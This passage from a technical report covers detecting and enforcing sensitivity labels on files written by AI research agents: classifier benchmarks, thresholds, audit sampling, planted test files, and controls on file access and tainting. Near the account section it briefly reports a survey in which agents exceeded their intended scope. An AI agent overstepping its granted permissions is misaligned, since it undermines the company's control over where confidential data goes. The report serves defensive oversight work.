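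Finer distinctions were much harder. TorchSight chose the correct one of 51 subcategories only 48% of the time. GPT-5 was correct 12% of the time, often erring because it made up its own subcategory names. A research company that divides its findings into compartments needs distinctions at least as fine as these.

To check the labels, two reviewers relabeled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. TorchSight had disagreed with the original label on 25 of them, and the reviewers judged the label wrong in 15 of those cases. After these corrections, and without five ambiguous documents, TorchSight scored 90.8%, below both of its main results. That score means 18 errors in 195 documents, but the reviewers had confirmed only ten of the 25 disagreements as the model's mistakes. The other eight errors may be documents where TorchSight had agreed with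 a wrong label, perhaps because its training data contained the same kind of error.

### Sentences that reveal government deliberations

The internal deliberations that Larooij and Graus looked for are exempt from release under the US Freedom of Information Act. They used 4,502 sentences from the Clinton White House files of two officials, of which an earlier research team had marked 29% as deliberative. They rank the systems mainly by recall and by F2, which gives recall more weight than precision:

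F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The table shows some of their results alongside the earlier team's score for BERT.

| System | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on these files | 73.0% | 71.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked a plain question | 70.8% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, with written reasoning and examples | 54.2% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
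| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked a plain question | 55.4% | 80.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written reasoning and examples | 55.8% | 76.0% | 70.9% |

The better prompt raised the small model's recall by 34 points but also caused many false alarms. At its best settings, the model wrongly flagged about 27% of the harmless sentences, compared with about 11% for BERT. BERT still had a higher F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, than every language model and prompt. The small model is better only if missing a sensitive sentence is much worse than flagging a harmless one.

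BERT had another advantage because it had probably trained on sentences from the same documents it was tested on. The earlier team had mixed sentences from all the files before dividing them into training and test sets. On the batch where the earlier classifiers did worst, BERT's recall fell to 57%, while Qwen's was 75% with the better prompt and Gemini's was 83%. This supports the idea that a model working from written rules handles unfamiliar material better than one trained on examples.

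Larooij and Graus also had a second model criticize the first one's answer and a third settle any disagreement, which made the small model's results worse. In a sample of 1,538 cases where the third model sided with the critic, the change was right 740 times, and 476 of the wrong changes labeled a deliberative sentence as not deliberative. A second opinion from the same model may therefore not make a company's labeler safer.

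The study has three main weaknesses. The researchers tried eight prompting methods per model and reported the best one's score on the same sentences they had used to choose it, which slightly inflates the result. They showed the models each sentence without its document, though a real reviewer would see both. They also left out a fifth batch, as the earlier team had, because only 8% of its sentences were deliberative. That batch was probably the most similar to a company's file store, where sensitive items are rare.

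### Personal information in company emails

*A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2026) describes a test set of 129,821 emails from the energy company Enron, of which only about 13% are sensitive. An email counts as sensitive if it is personal, even when its setting is professional, as with a note wishing a job applicant luck.

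The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless emails that a classifier does not flag. Random guessing scores 50%. A trained language model called T5 scored 84% and logistic regression 79%. Three models that received only instructions, or instructions and three examples, scored between 52% and 57%.

But people had labeled only 1,702 of the emails. McKechnie and colleagues trained a T5 model on those and used it to label the rest. On emails that people had labeled, its precision was 47% and its recall 53%. If the rest of its labels are about as good, a perfect judge of the emails would appear to have only 53% precision and 47% recall, because it would be scored against wrong labels. The T5 classifier in the test scored higher, with 60% precision and 76% recall, which it could do only by reproducing some of the labeling model's mistakes.

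The prompted models did worse than a perfect judge would have, so bad labels don't fully explain their low scores. The best of them, an older-generation Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, had 21% precision and 33% recall. The test can't show how much better a current model would do, and a company that creates test labels with software will have the same problem.

### Passwords and keys in code

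On TorchSight's synthetic documents, Dobrovolskyi's patterns identified 84% of the files that contained credentials. Scanners did much worse on the code of real websites. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) examined about 2,000 web applications at one organization and found 113 that sent working credentials to every visitor's browser. He listed 194 such credentials and ran nine scanners on the code.

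The best scanner that only reads code found 36.6% of the credentials. The best one designed to inspect running applications found 77.8%, with a precision of about 86%. No scanner found 27 of the credentials, or 13.9%. Some of the credentials that were found had been encrypted in the code next to their decryption key, so they became visible only when the program ran. A research agent's script can also hide a credential until it runs, for instance by assembling it from two strings.

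The test also gives some indication of how well newer language models do. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed 247 candidate credentials, and GPT-5.5 independently agreed with 207 of those judgments. People then reviewed the candidates and searched by hand to produce a final list of 194. Opus had found 167 of these (86%). This score isn't independent, because the list was built partly from Opus's candidates, but people still found 27 credentials that a strong model from 2026 had missed.

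Gorijala discloses that he developed one of the tools in the comparison. The figures come from a single organization that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud. The code was compressed for browsers and had already been through the organization's checks, so the low scores for ordinary scanners don't show how they would perform on a research repository. Another test of live web traffic, *SecretSifter* (2026), has the same limits.

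*SecretSifter*'s developer knew what kinds of credentials the organization used when he wrote the detection rules, and he warns that the recall figures don't predict performance elsewhere. He can't share the test set because it contains real credentials.

In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model that marks personal data and secrets in text. They warn that it can miss credentials that are in new or project-specific formats or are split up by surrounding code. It can also flag harmless hashes, placeholders and sample keys. A company should therefore test any scanner on its own files before relying on it.

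### How often people disagree

Every accuracy figure here measures agreement with someone's labels, and people make mistakes and differ in their judgment. Suppose two reviewers sort documents into sensitive and harmless, each is wrong at the same rate *e*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

A perfect labeler that someone scored against one reviewer's labels would then have an accuracy of 1 − *e*.

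| Two reviewers agree on | A perfect labeler would score |
|---|---|
| 98.5% of documents | 99.2% |
| 95% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 88.7% |
| 70% | 81.6% |

BERT's 89.1% would be about as good as the labels allow if two officials would have agreed on only 80% of the diplomatic cables, but it would leave a lot of room for improvement if they would have agreed on 98%. Each cable has only one official marking, so the test doesn't measure how often officials would agree. Reviewers probably also make some of the same mistakes, for instance when a rule is unclear. Those shared mistakes would raise their agreement without making them more accurate, so the table would be too optimistic.

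The two reviewers of TorchSight's test documents agreed on 197 of 200 (98.5%). That is high, but most of the documents were clear-cut, the categories were fixed, and nothing in the study suggests that the reviewers were declassification professionals. The two language models agreed on 84% of the candidate web credentials. Larooij and Graus call sensitivity classification inherently subjective and note that the law leaves room for different readings, but their sentences have only one set of labels. None of these studies measures how often trained reviewers disagree about the same document.

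They also do not compare software with government reviewers at work. Larooij and Graus cite earlier research in which suggestions from a classifier made human reviewers substantially faster and more accurate. That supports using software to help reviewers more than it supports letting software decide alone. Zainab and colleagues list a 2019 classifier for government records with a balanced accuracy of 70%, well below the scores on cables.

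Wrong labels are easier to find than cases where people reasonably disagree. De Bourcy and colleagues reviewed the cases their model appeared to get wrong in a large public test set of personal data, and found many where the model was right and the label was wrong. However, checking only the cases where the model and the label disagree biases the result, because corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. This check misses labels that are wrong in the same way as the model's answers, so a fair check also needs a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

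### How far the results carry over to research findings

The test sets differ from agents' output in their form and in how much of it is sensitive.

| Test | Typical item | Share sensitive | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zainab and colleagues | A cable, often under 300 words | 52% | US officials |
| Dobrovolskyi, main test | A synthetic document, cut at 6,000 characters | 75% | The system's developer |
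| Larooij and Graus | One sentence | 29% | An earlier research team |
| McKechnie and colleagues | An email | 13% | Mostly a language model |

Sensitive files are probably far rarer in a research store than in any of these test sets, so precision would be much lower there.

Results on credentials carry over best to agents' output, because agents' logs and scripts contain the same kinds of keys as other software. Results on personal data should carry over reasonably well to the names and addresses in transcripts. The 89% accuracy on cables does not carry over, because sensitive cables often differ in subject from harmless ones, whereas secret research reports often cover the same subjects as harmless ones.

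Deliberative sentences are more like research findings in that both are short passages without a fixed pattern, but deliberative ones have a recognizable style. Among the sentences that every version of the prompt classified correctly, 85% of the deliberative ones contained words such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the others, and 75% contained words such as "could" or "should", compared with 17%. The exemption protects opinions and recommendations and generally leaves out plain facts. Research findings are usually plain facts, such as that filtering works best from the halfway point, and they lack this style.

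None of the tests above measures how well a classifier can tell what is new. A reader can tell from a medical record alone that it is private, but to find out whether a training setting is new, a labeler has to check it against the company's register and the literature.

A public test of automatic sensitivity judgments would need findings that companies once kept secret and have since released, each paired with the literature as it stood at the time. Even then, newer language models may have been trained on the published findings and could wrongly label them harmless, as common knowledge.

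## Testing a labeler and choosing its threshold

Since no public test contains machine-learning findings, a company has to test its labeler on its own files. The test shows how rare sensitive files are and how often the labeler is wrong on each type of file. The company needs both figures to choose a threshold, the score above which the labeler flags a file.

### Building a test set from the company's own files

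The test starts with a random sample of everything the agents wrote over a recent period, including scratch files, logs and transcripts. The sample should be random because people who pick files by hand tend to choose the finished reports they remember. It also gives an estimate of prevalence, the share of files that are sensitive. If 20 of 2,000 sampled files are sensitive, the best estimate is 1%, and the true share is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%.

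Next, the company removes any marks that reveal the label. Zainab and colleagues removed three kinds from their diplomatic cables: paragraph codes such as "(S)", sentences that stated the classification, and distribution notices. They kept similar words that were part of a cable's subject, as in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements. Then they listed the 15 terms that counted most toward each class in a word-based classifier and found only ordinary vocabulary. A company can easily repeat this check. If HERON or a project's directory name is near the top of the list, some marks remain. Agents also leave marks in file paths, branch names and comments copied from labeled sources.

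A test with the marks removed covers only the content check. The company should then run the whole labeler with the inherited labels intact to see how many more sensitive files inheritance catches.

Two people label each file separately, without seeing each other's answers or the labeler's. They need the classification guide, the register of earlier findings and clearance for the file's compartment, so different compartments may need different pairs. They also need practice. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), two researchers checked 2,250 messages written by agents for personal details that users had called sensitive. They drafted a guideline from a few cases, labeled another batch separately, and discussed their disagreements to improve the guideline. After two rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa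 measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Percent agreement is misleading when sensitive files are rare. Two people who each flagged a random 1% of files would agree on 98% of them, but their kappa would be zero.

Deciding whether a finding is new is harder than deciding whether a message mentions a listed detail, and is more like making a legal judgment. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020), two attorneys labeled the same 447 paragraphs for the exemption that protects government deliberations. They disagreed on 75, for a kappa of 0.67. In *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), three people who were given written guidelines and a training workshop labeled 1,073 sentences from documents in the Monsanto litigation. All three agreed on only 66% of the sentences.

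The two reviewers should discuss each disagreement and refer any they can't settle to the person responsible for the relevant guide entry. The company should also record how often they disagreed before discussion. If reviewers disagree on 17% of files, as the attorneys did, and their mistakes are independent, a perfect labeler would match only about 91% of one reviewer's labels.

The company should report results separately for reports, code, settings files, logs and transcripts, because a good score on reports can hide a poor one on code. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If the labeler flags 31 of 50 sensitive code files, its recall on code could be from 48% to 74%. At 1% prevalence, finding 50 sensitive files of each of four types would take about 20,000 random files, and two people spending two minutes each per file would need over 1,300 hours. It takes less time to read a larger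 share of the flagged files than of the unflagged ones, since sensitive files are more common among them, and to weight the results by the size of each group.

### How rarity changes the results

The BERT classifier that Zainab and colleagues trained had 86.7% recall and 92.2% precision on cables of which 52.4% were sensitive. Its false-positive rate follows from those three numbers. With recall *r*, prevalence *p* and precision *P*,

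*f* = *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *P*)/*P* = 0.867 × 0.524/0.476 × 0.078/0.922 ≈ 8.1%.

The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 100,000 artifacts a day.

| Share sensitive | Sensitive artifacts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 52,400 | 45,410 | 3,840 | 92% |
| 13% | 13,000 | 11,270 | 7,010 | 62% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 867 | 7,980 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 87 | 8,050 | 1% |

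The 13% row matches the email collection of McKechnie and colleagues, who note that other collections of potentially sensitive documents have similar shares.

Writing precision as odds separates the effect of the labeler from the effect of prevalence:

correct flags : false alarms = (*r*/*f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

BERT's recall is about 10.8 times its false-positive rate, so at 1% prevalence it raises about nine false alarms per correct flag. At the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 8.1% to about 0.9% for half its flags to be correct.

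Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins. He assumed a network with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. If the detector caught all of those records, two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at one in 1,000. At the higher rate, he expected staff to stop responding to alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that security researchers still had no clear idea how low the false-positive rate needs to be.

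Newer models have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on checking citations in research papers. If 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. In *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview screened studies for medical reviews. Only 0.5% to 2% of the records were relevant, and the model's precision ranged from 2% to 15%.

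Rarity can also change which tool is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. At 1% prevalence, one detector had 57% precision and a combination of several had 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. A company comparing labelers should therefore look at the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which doesn't depend on prevalence, before overall accuracy.

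These calculations assume that only the share of sensitive files changes and that the files within each class look the same as before. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls this prevalence shift. This assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. A research store has many dependency lists and plotting scripts that are easy to clear, which would lower the false-positive rate, but it also has many harmless reports on the same topics as the secret ones, which would raise it.

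### Choosing a threshold from costs

Many classifiers give each file a probability of being sensitive and flag it if the probability is at least 50%. That threshold makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same. If a file has probability *q* of being sensitive, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*(false alarm), and passing it has an expected cost of *q* × *C*(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

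*q* ≥ *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)).

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. To use it, a company has to estimate the cost of a miss, which is much less than the value of the finding because most unflagged files never leave the company. Suppose a finding is worth $10 million and one in 10,000 unflagged copies reaches a rival. A miss then costs $1,000 on average. If a false alarm costs $10 in reviewing time and delay, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the labeler should flag a file even when it is 99% likely to be harmless.

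Elkan warns that people often measure the costs of different outcomes from different baselines. In this example, each correct flag also takes $10 of a reviewer's time. Including that cost raises the threshold only from 0.99% to 1.00%, but the change would be larger if reviews were more expensive.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, and a classifier trained on a set that is half sensitive gives probabilities that are far too high for a store where 1% is sensitive. Elkan proves a formula for the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

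new odds = old odds × [*p*(new)/(1 − *p*(new))] / [*p*(old)/(1 − *p*(old))]

If BERT gives a file a 90% chance of being sensitive, the odds are 9 to 1. Moving from 52.4% to 1% prevalence multiplies those odds by about 0.0092, so the corrected probability is about 7.6%.

Reversing the correction turns the 1% threshold into a raw score of about 52%, which is almost the default by coincidence. A miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, but harmless files are also about 100 times as common as sensitive ones, so the two effects nearly cancel. Ling and Sheng (2008) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that prevalence and costs are interchangeable in this way. With the same costs, the raw threshold would be about 92% if 0.1% of files were sensitive and about 17% if 5% were. A company that is unsure of its prevalence should calculate the threshold for several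 plausible values.

The correction can't fix scores that were already unreliable, such as the high confidence that Zainab and colleagues' later system often assigned to its wrong answers. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative that needs only a good ranking of files from least to most suspicious. The company tries several thresholds on labeled files and keeps the one with the lowest cost. The middle row below uses BERT's rates, and the other two use invented rates. All three assume 100,000 artifacts a day, 1% prevalence and $10 per false alarm.

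| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Daily cost if a miss costs $200 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict evidence needed | 70% | 1% | **$69,900** | $309,900 | $1,509,900 |
| Middle | 86.7% | 8.1% | $106,400 | **$212,800** | $744,800 |
| Flag on slight suspicion | 95% | 25% | $257,500 | $297,500 | **$497,500** |

The company can also work out how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify each setting. Moving from the first row to the second catches 167 more sensitive files a day but adds 6,990 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the second row to the third is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 200 times as bad.

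scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, shows how much this search can achieve. On a set of loan applications where accepting a bad customer cost five times as much as rejecting a good one, moving the threshold cut the total cost on the test data from 232 to 134. When the tutorial searched for the threshold on the same data that had trained the classifier, the search overfitted. A company therefore needs one set of files for training, another for choosing the threshold and a third for the final test.

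The threshold should usually vary by file, because some misses do more harm than others. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, the cost of a miss depends on the size of the payment. Similarly, a one-page summary that contains a whole recipe should have a lower threshold than a log of unnamed numbers. The $10 figure also holds only while reviewers keep up. Once they start ignoring flags, each extra false alarm makes them more likely to overlook a real one.

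A language model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust. The company can ask the model for a score and check on the test set how often files with each score are sensitive, or change how the written policy treats doubtful cases.

### Estimating misses from the files that passed

Reviewing flagged files measures the labeler's precision but not how many sensitive files it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no number of checks on the selected files can put a useful limit on how much the selection missed. To estimate the misses, someone has to read a random sample of the files the labeler passed as harmless.

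Lawyers do this when software selects documents for a court case. They call the share of relevant documents among the rejected ones elusion, which Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes as the "error rate of the discard pile". In the 1% example, the labeler flags about 8,850 files a day and passes about 91,150, of which 133 are sensitive, so the elusion is about 0.15%.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the passed files and find four sensitive ones, which suggests about 120 misses among all the passed files. If reviewers have also confirmed 867 correct flags, recall is 867/(867 + 120), or about 88%. Because this estimate is based on only four sensitive files, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 311, which puts recall between 74% and 96%.

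Lawyers' examples show similar uncertainty. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal evidence, gives an example in which three finds in a sample of 1,078 leave recall anywhere from 83% to 99%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors grossly exaggerate how precisely a sample can measure recall. A random sample of 3,000 files from the whole store has an advertised margin of error of about two percentage points, but if 1% of files are sensitive, the sample contains only about 30 of them, and the margin for recall is about 12 points.

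A low elusion rate can also hide poor recall. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of the items in a store are relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant items the selection missed make up at most 0.5% of all items. This guarantees only 50% recall.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents people have already reviewed. A labeler needs the same check, because a reviewer may wrongly clear a sensitive file that the labeler flagged.

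### When the sample contains no misses

By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* passed files contains no sensitive files, then at most about 3/*n* of all passed files are sensitive, with 95% confidence. This is because, if a share *m* of the passed files is sensitive, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. For example, finding none in a sample of 3,000 files means a rate of at most about 0.1%, with the same confidence.

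For the store with 1% prevalence, 0.1% of the passed files is about 91 files, so the labeler misses at most about 91 sensitive files a day and recall is at least 90%. At 0.1% prevalence, the labeler catches 87 sensitive files a day, so the same clean sample shows only that recall is at least about 49%.

Rare misses need large samples because the required number of files grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses. Showing that fewer than ten of the 91,150 files are sensitive would take a sample of about 24,000, roughly a quarter of the pile, with no sensitive files in it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing which files to read can avoid this proportional growth, even if reviewers also read every flagged file.

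The limit also depends on how well reviewers recognize sensitive files. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harmful events. If reviewers recognize only 80% of sensitive files and find none in 3,000, the rate could still be as high as about 0.125%. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 60 of the 3,000 files were reports, up to 5% of the passed reports could still be sensitive.

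*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review, used a language model to screen papers. The researchers checked 90 papers that the model had rejected with high confidence, found none relevant, and accepted the other high-confidence rejections unread. By the rule of three, the error rate among those rejections could still have been as high as 3.3%. A larger sample with no errors would have lowered that limit. The researchers also checked 60 medium-confidence rejections and marked nine for another look. They were right to sample a larger share of the less certain group, and a company can do the same with files that scored just below the threshold.

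When reviewers sample some file types at a higher rate than others, they need to weight each type's miss rate by the number of files of that type. Suppose the labeler passed 80,000 logs and 1,000 reports, and reviewers find two misses in a sample of 2,000 logs and five in a sample of 500 reports. That suggests 80 missed logs and ten missed reports, or 90 misses in total. Treating the 2,500 files as one random sample would give about 227.

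*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used this method to check a literature search. A second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers, including at least two for each reason for exclusion, and found seven that belonged in the review. After weighting, the estimated error rate was 4.5%, with a range of 0.7% to 8.4%. The paper notes that this check can't find papers the search never returned. Likewise, an audit of passed files can't find files the labeler never received, such as notes in a temporary directory.

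If the company uses the misses it finds to improve the labeler, it needs a new sample to measure the improved version.

### One insight in fifty files

The calculations so far treat each file separately, but one insight usually ends up in many files. If 50 files contain the same insight and the labeler's errors are independent, then at 86.7% recall it misses six or seven of the files on average (50 × 0.133). Its chance of flagging all 50 is less than one in a thousand. For a 95% chance of flagging all 50, it would need a recall of about 99.9%.

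Recall per insight therefore depends on what counts as success. If errors are independent, the labeler will almost certainly flag at least one of the 50 files, which is enough to alert a person. That person can add the finding to the guide so that software can look for the other copies. Until someone does that, anyone with access to the six or seven unflagged files can still read the finding.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A labeler that fails to recognize the importance of a starting point of 50% will probably miss it in every settings file. Correlated errors leave the average number of missed files the same but change their distribution. In the middle row of the table, the labeler has 98% recall on four fifths of insights and 41.5% on the rest.

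| Errors on copies of one insight | Average missed out of 50 | Insights with every copy flagged | Insights with no copy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.65 | Under 0.1% | Almost none |
| One fifth of insights are hard | 6.65 | 29% | Almost none |
| Identical for all copies | 6.65 | 86.7% | 13.3% |

When the errors are identical, more insights are fully protected, but more than one in eight goes entirely unnoticed. Nobody receives an alert for those, so no later step corrects the mistake. This is the worst case for a company that relies on alerts to discover new findings.

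Correlated errors also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose it has 1,000 sensitive files, 50 for each of 20 insights, and errors on files with the same insight have correlation ρ. The set then gives about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 49ρ) independent files, which is 39 if ρ is 0.5. The test set should therefore cover as many different insights as possible, and no insight should appear in both the files used to choose the threshold and the files used for the final test.

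A company can measure recall per insight by choosing 30 known findings and tracing their copies through its tool-call logs. For each finding, it records the share of copies flagged and whether any were flagged. If the labeler flagged at least one copy of each finding, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the share of findings it would miss entirely.

### Planted documents

Real sensitive files are too scarce to test the labeler every week, so the company can plant test files whose correct labels it already knows. Staff write made-up findings as summaries, settings files, logs and code changes, then send them through the same route as real output. They should also plant harmless look-alikes, such as a textbook training loop, to track false alarms.

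With 200 planted sensitive documents a week, a labeler with 87% recall would normally catch between 82% and 91% of them, so a fall to 75% would stand out. Like canary variants, the planted documents must stay out of the stores that agents read, and the labeler must not have access to the list of them.

The results apply only to documents like the ones planted. If the labeler flags all 300 documents in a test, its miss rate is probably below 1% for findings written in that style, but it may still miss findings written in styles that nobody thought to imitate. The company should keep part of the planted set fixed, so that results are comparable from week to week, and replace the rest regularly.

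### Re-testing and signs of drift

The company should retest the labeler whenever it changes the labeler's model, instructions or classification guide. It should also retest when a new project begins or when the research agents start using a new model, because the agents may then write differently. Baron and colleagues' classifiers reached F1 scores between 70% and 83% when training and test conditions matched, but a change of reviewer or topic made the task harder.

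When the company changes the labeler, it can run the old and new versions on the same files, so that any difference in results comes from the labeler and not the sample. Reviewers then need to read only the files that the two versions label differently. If there are 150 such files out of 10,000, the reading takes an afternoon. For a new project, the company needs a fresh sample of that project's output.

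The number of flags is the easiest figure to watch between tests, but it is a poor measure of misses. In the 1% example, the labeler raises about 8,850 flags a day. If its recall halved, it would still raise about 8,410, only 5% fewer, because most flags are false alarms. A large change in the number of flags usually means that the agents' output has changed or that the labeler handles harmless files differently.

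Several other signs are more useful:

- the labeler's recall on planted documents falls;
- a sample of passed files contains more misses than earlier samples did;
- people lower more of its labels than before, or report more files that it should have flagged;
- inherited labels and content checks start to disagree more often;
- one file type or project suddenly produces no flags.

Some variation is normal, so the company needs a rule for when to investigate. One rule from quality control is to investigate after eight results in a row on the same side of the usual average. If nothing has changed, the chance of this for any given eight results is less than 1%. The rule is slow when results arrive monthly, and *The Aggregate Point Rule for Identifying Shifts*, a paper on quality measurement in health care, points out that it can miss smaller changes altogether. For example, seven results above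 the average, then two below, then six above don't trigger the rule, even though having 13 of 15 results on one side is slightly less likely by chance than eight in a row. Counting how many of the last 15 results are on one side would catch that case.

When a test confirms that recall has fallen, the company has to fix the labeler and run the corrected version on every file that passed since the last good test. At 100,000 files a day, that means up to 700,000 files with weekly tests and about nine million with quarterly tests.

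## Enforcing labels when agents read, write and send data

Suppose the researcher from the near-duplicate experiment asks an agent to repeat it on a larger model, push the code to her team's repository, and send the data team a short note on the result. The agent needs files from the HERON compartment, which the data team is not allowed to see. Software can compare labels with permissions at five points: when the agent logs in, opens a file, saves a file, calls a tool, and sends something to another system or person.

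When an agent reads, writes or sends data, the software can block the action, mask the sensitive part and let the rest through, or let everything through and alert someone. Suppose a note says that starting the filter at 50% of training steps saves a fifth of the computing power. Blocking stops the whole note, including any harmless sentences. If the software masks "50%", the sentence still reveals the idea of starting partway through training, so masking suits passwords and keys much better than findings. An alert helps only if someone can still undo the action, which is impossible once a colleague has read the note.

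### The agent's account

An agent that works under the researcher's own login can open everything she can, and the logs won't show which of them opened a file. With a separate account, the agent can have only those of her permissions that the job requires:

permissions(agent) = permissions(researcher) ∩ needs(job).

At RAND's third security level, access depends on a combination of attributes, such as the user's role, project, compartment and location, and the device's state. Administrators get elevated rights only for a stated reason, such as a support ticket, and those rights expire automatically. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these measures mainly for staff, but the measures suit agents well. The agent's account for this job could be limited to reading HERON files and writing to one branch of the repository, and it could expire after two days.

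Blocking is the natural response here because an account either has a permission or lacks it. Alerts are useful for actions that are permitted but unusual. RAND's third level includes software that learns the normal behavior of users and service accounts and raises an alert when that behavior changes. A two-day account has no history to learn from, so the company would have to compare its behavior with that of earlier jobs of the same kind.

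If an account has no recorded clearance, the software should give it the lowest clearance level. If the login service doesn't respond, the agent should wait. Training runs already on the cluster can continue, because they need no new permissions and stopping them would waste chip time.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, 92% of respondents were not confident that their existing login systems could manage the risks from AI and other non-human accounts. Another study, which the group announced in April 2026, found that more than half of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended scope.

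### Opening files

The software has to compare labels with the account's clearance before a search returns anything, because a title or a three-line excerpt can contain the finding. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can set a similar rule that excludes emails, Office files and PDFs with a chosen label from Copilot's processing. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) tests the rule with a Confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

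That reply confirms that a confidential message about the project exists. In most offices this is harmless and saves people some confusion. A research company may prefer to leave the file out of search results, but then an agent on another team might use weeks of chip time repeating a finished experiment. As a compromise, the software can omit the file and notify the compartment's owner, who decides whether the other team should know about it.

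Masking works at this point if someone has already identified the sensitive part. For example, the software could return the forty-row settings file without the two or three rows that reveal the discovery. Alerting is weak because once the agent has opened a restricted report, everything it writes inherits the report's label.

If a file has no label, the labeler can usually inspect it immediately, since an agent can wait a few seconds for a short file. If the inspection times out, the software should treat the file as unavailable and tell the researcher, because an average computed from 49 of 50 logs may be wrong.

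### Saving files

When the agent saves its new settings file, the operating system can attach the session's label as a tag that stays with the file. The tag records the file's compartment, sensitivity and handling rules. The operating system uses it to restrict input and output, for instance by refusing to write the file to an unauthorized directory or sync it to cloud storage the company doesn't manage. It can also limit which programs may read or change the file. RAND's third level requires companies to keep insights only on file systems that support such tags.

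According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company can enforce labels with SELinux, a security extension of Linux. SELinux labels every file and running program and blocks any access that the policy doesn't permit. For the near-duplicate experiment, the policy might let the training program read HERON settings and let the plotting program read only metrics. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, and an incomplete rule can stop a legitimate run.

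File tags help only with files that a person or program has tagged. At RAND's fourth level, the kernel (the core of the operating system) also tracks what programs make from sensitive files, which is called file tainting. Suppose the agent runs a script that opens the tagged settings file and writes a chart. Because the script has read HERON material, the kernel gives the chart the same tag. If the agent then tries to copy the chart to an unmanaged network drive, the kernel blocks the copy unless someone has granted an explicit exemption, which is logged.

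Tainting amounts to label inheritance by the operating system, and it has the same problem of label creep. If a script opens one HERON file and then writes 200 charts, a simple version tags all 200. Running each step as a separate program limits the spread. The kernel tracks only activity on its own machine, so if the model runs on another machine, the agent software has to send the tag with the text and reattach it to the reply.

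RAND's fourth level also reduces what the tags have to protect by encrypting each compartment's files with separate keys, so even an administrator of the data team's servers can't read HERON files. In RAND's invented company, the data-team researcher who wants to learn about the training recipe now needs approval from two people in the recipe's compartment. A hardened transfer system re-encrypts the sanitized summary with her compartment's keys, and the company adds a marker that identifies her copy. The kernel then tags every document she bases on the summary, so the export limits apply to those documents too.

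Blocking an agent from saving a file can destroy hours of work, so it's better to save the file in a permitted directory under the session's label. Masking works well for credentials that a program prints into a log. Alerting is acceptable because the file hasn't left the company's control. If the content check times out, the file can stay under a strict provisional label. A file without any label should stay in quarantine, where only the agent's job and the labeler can open it.

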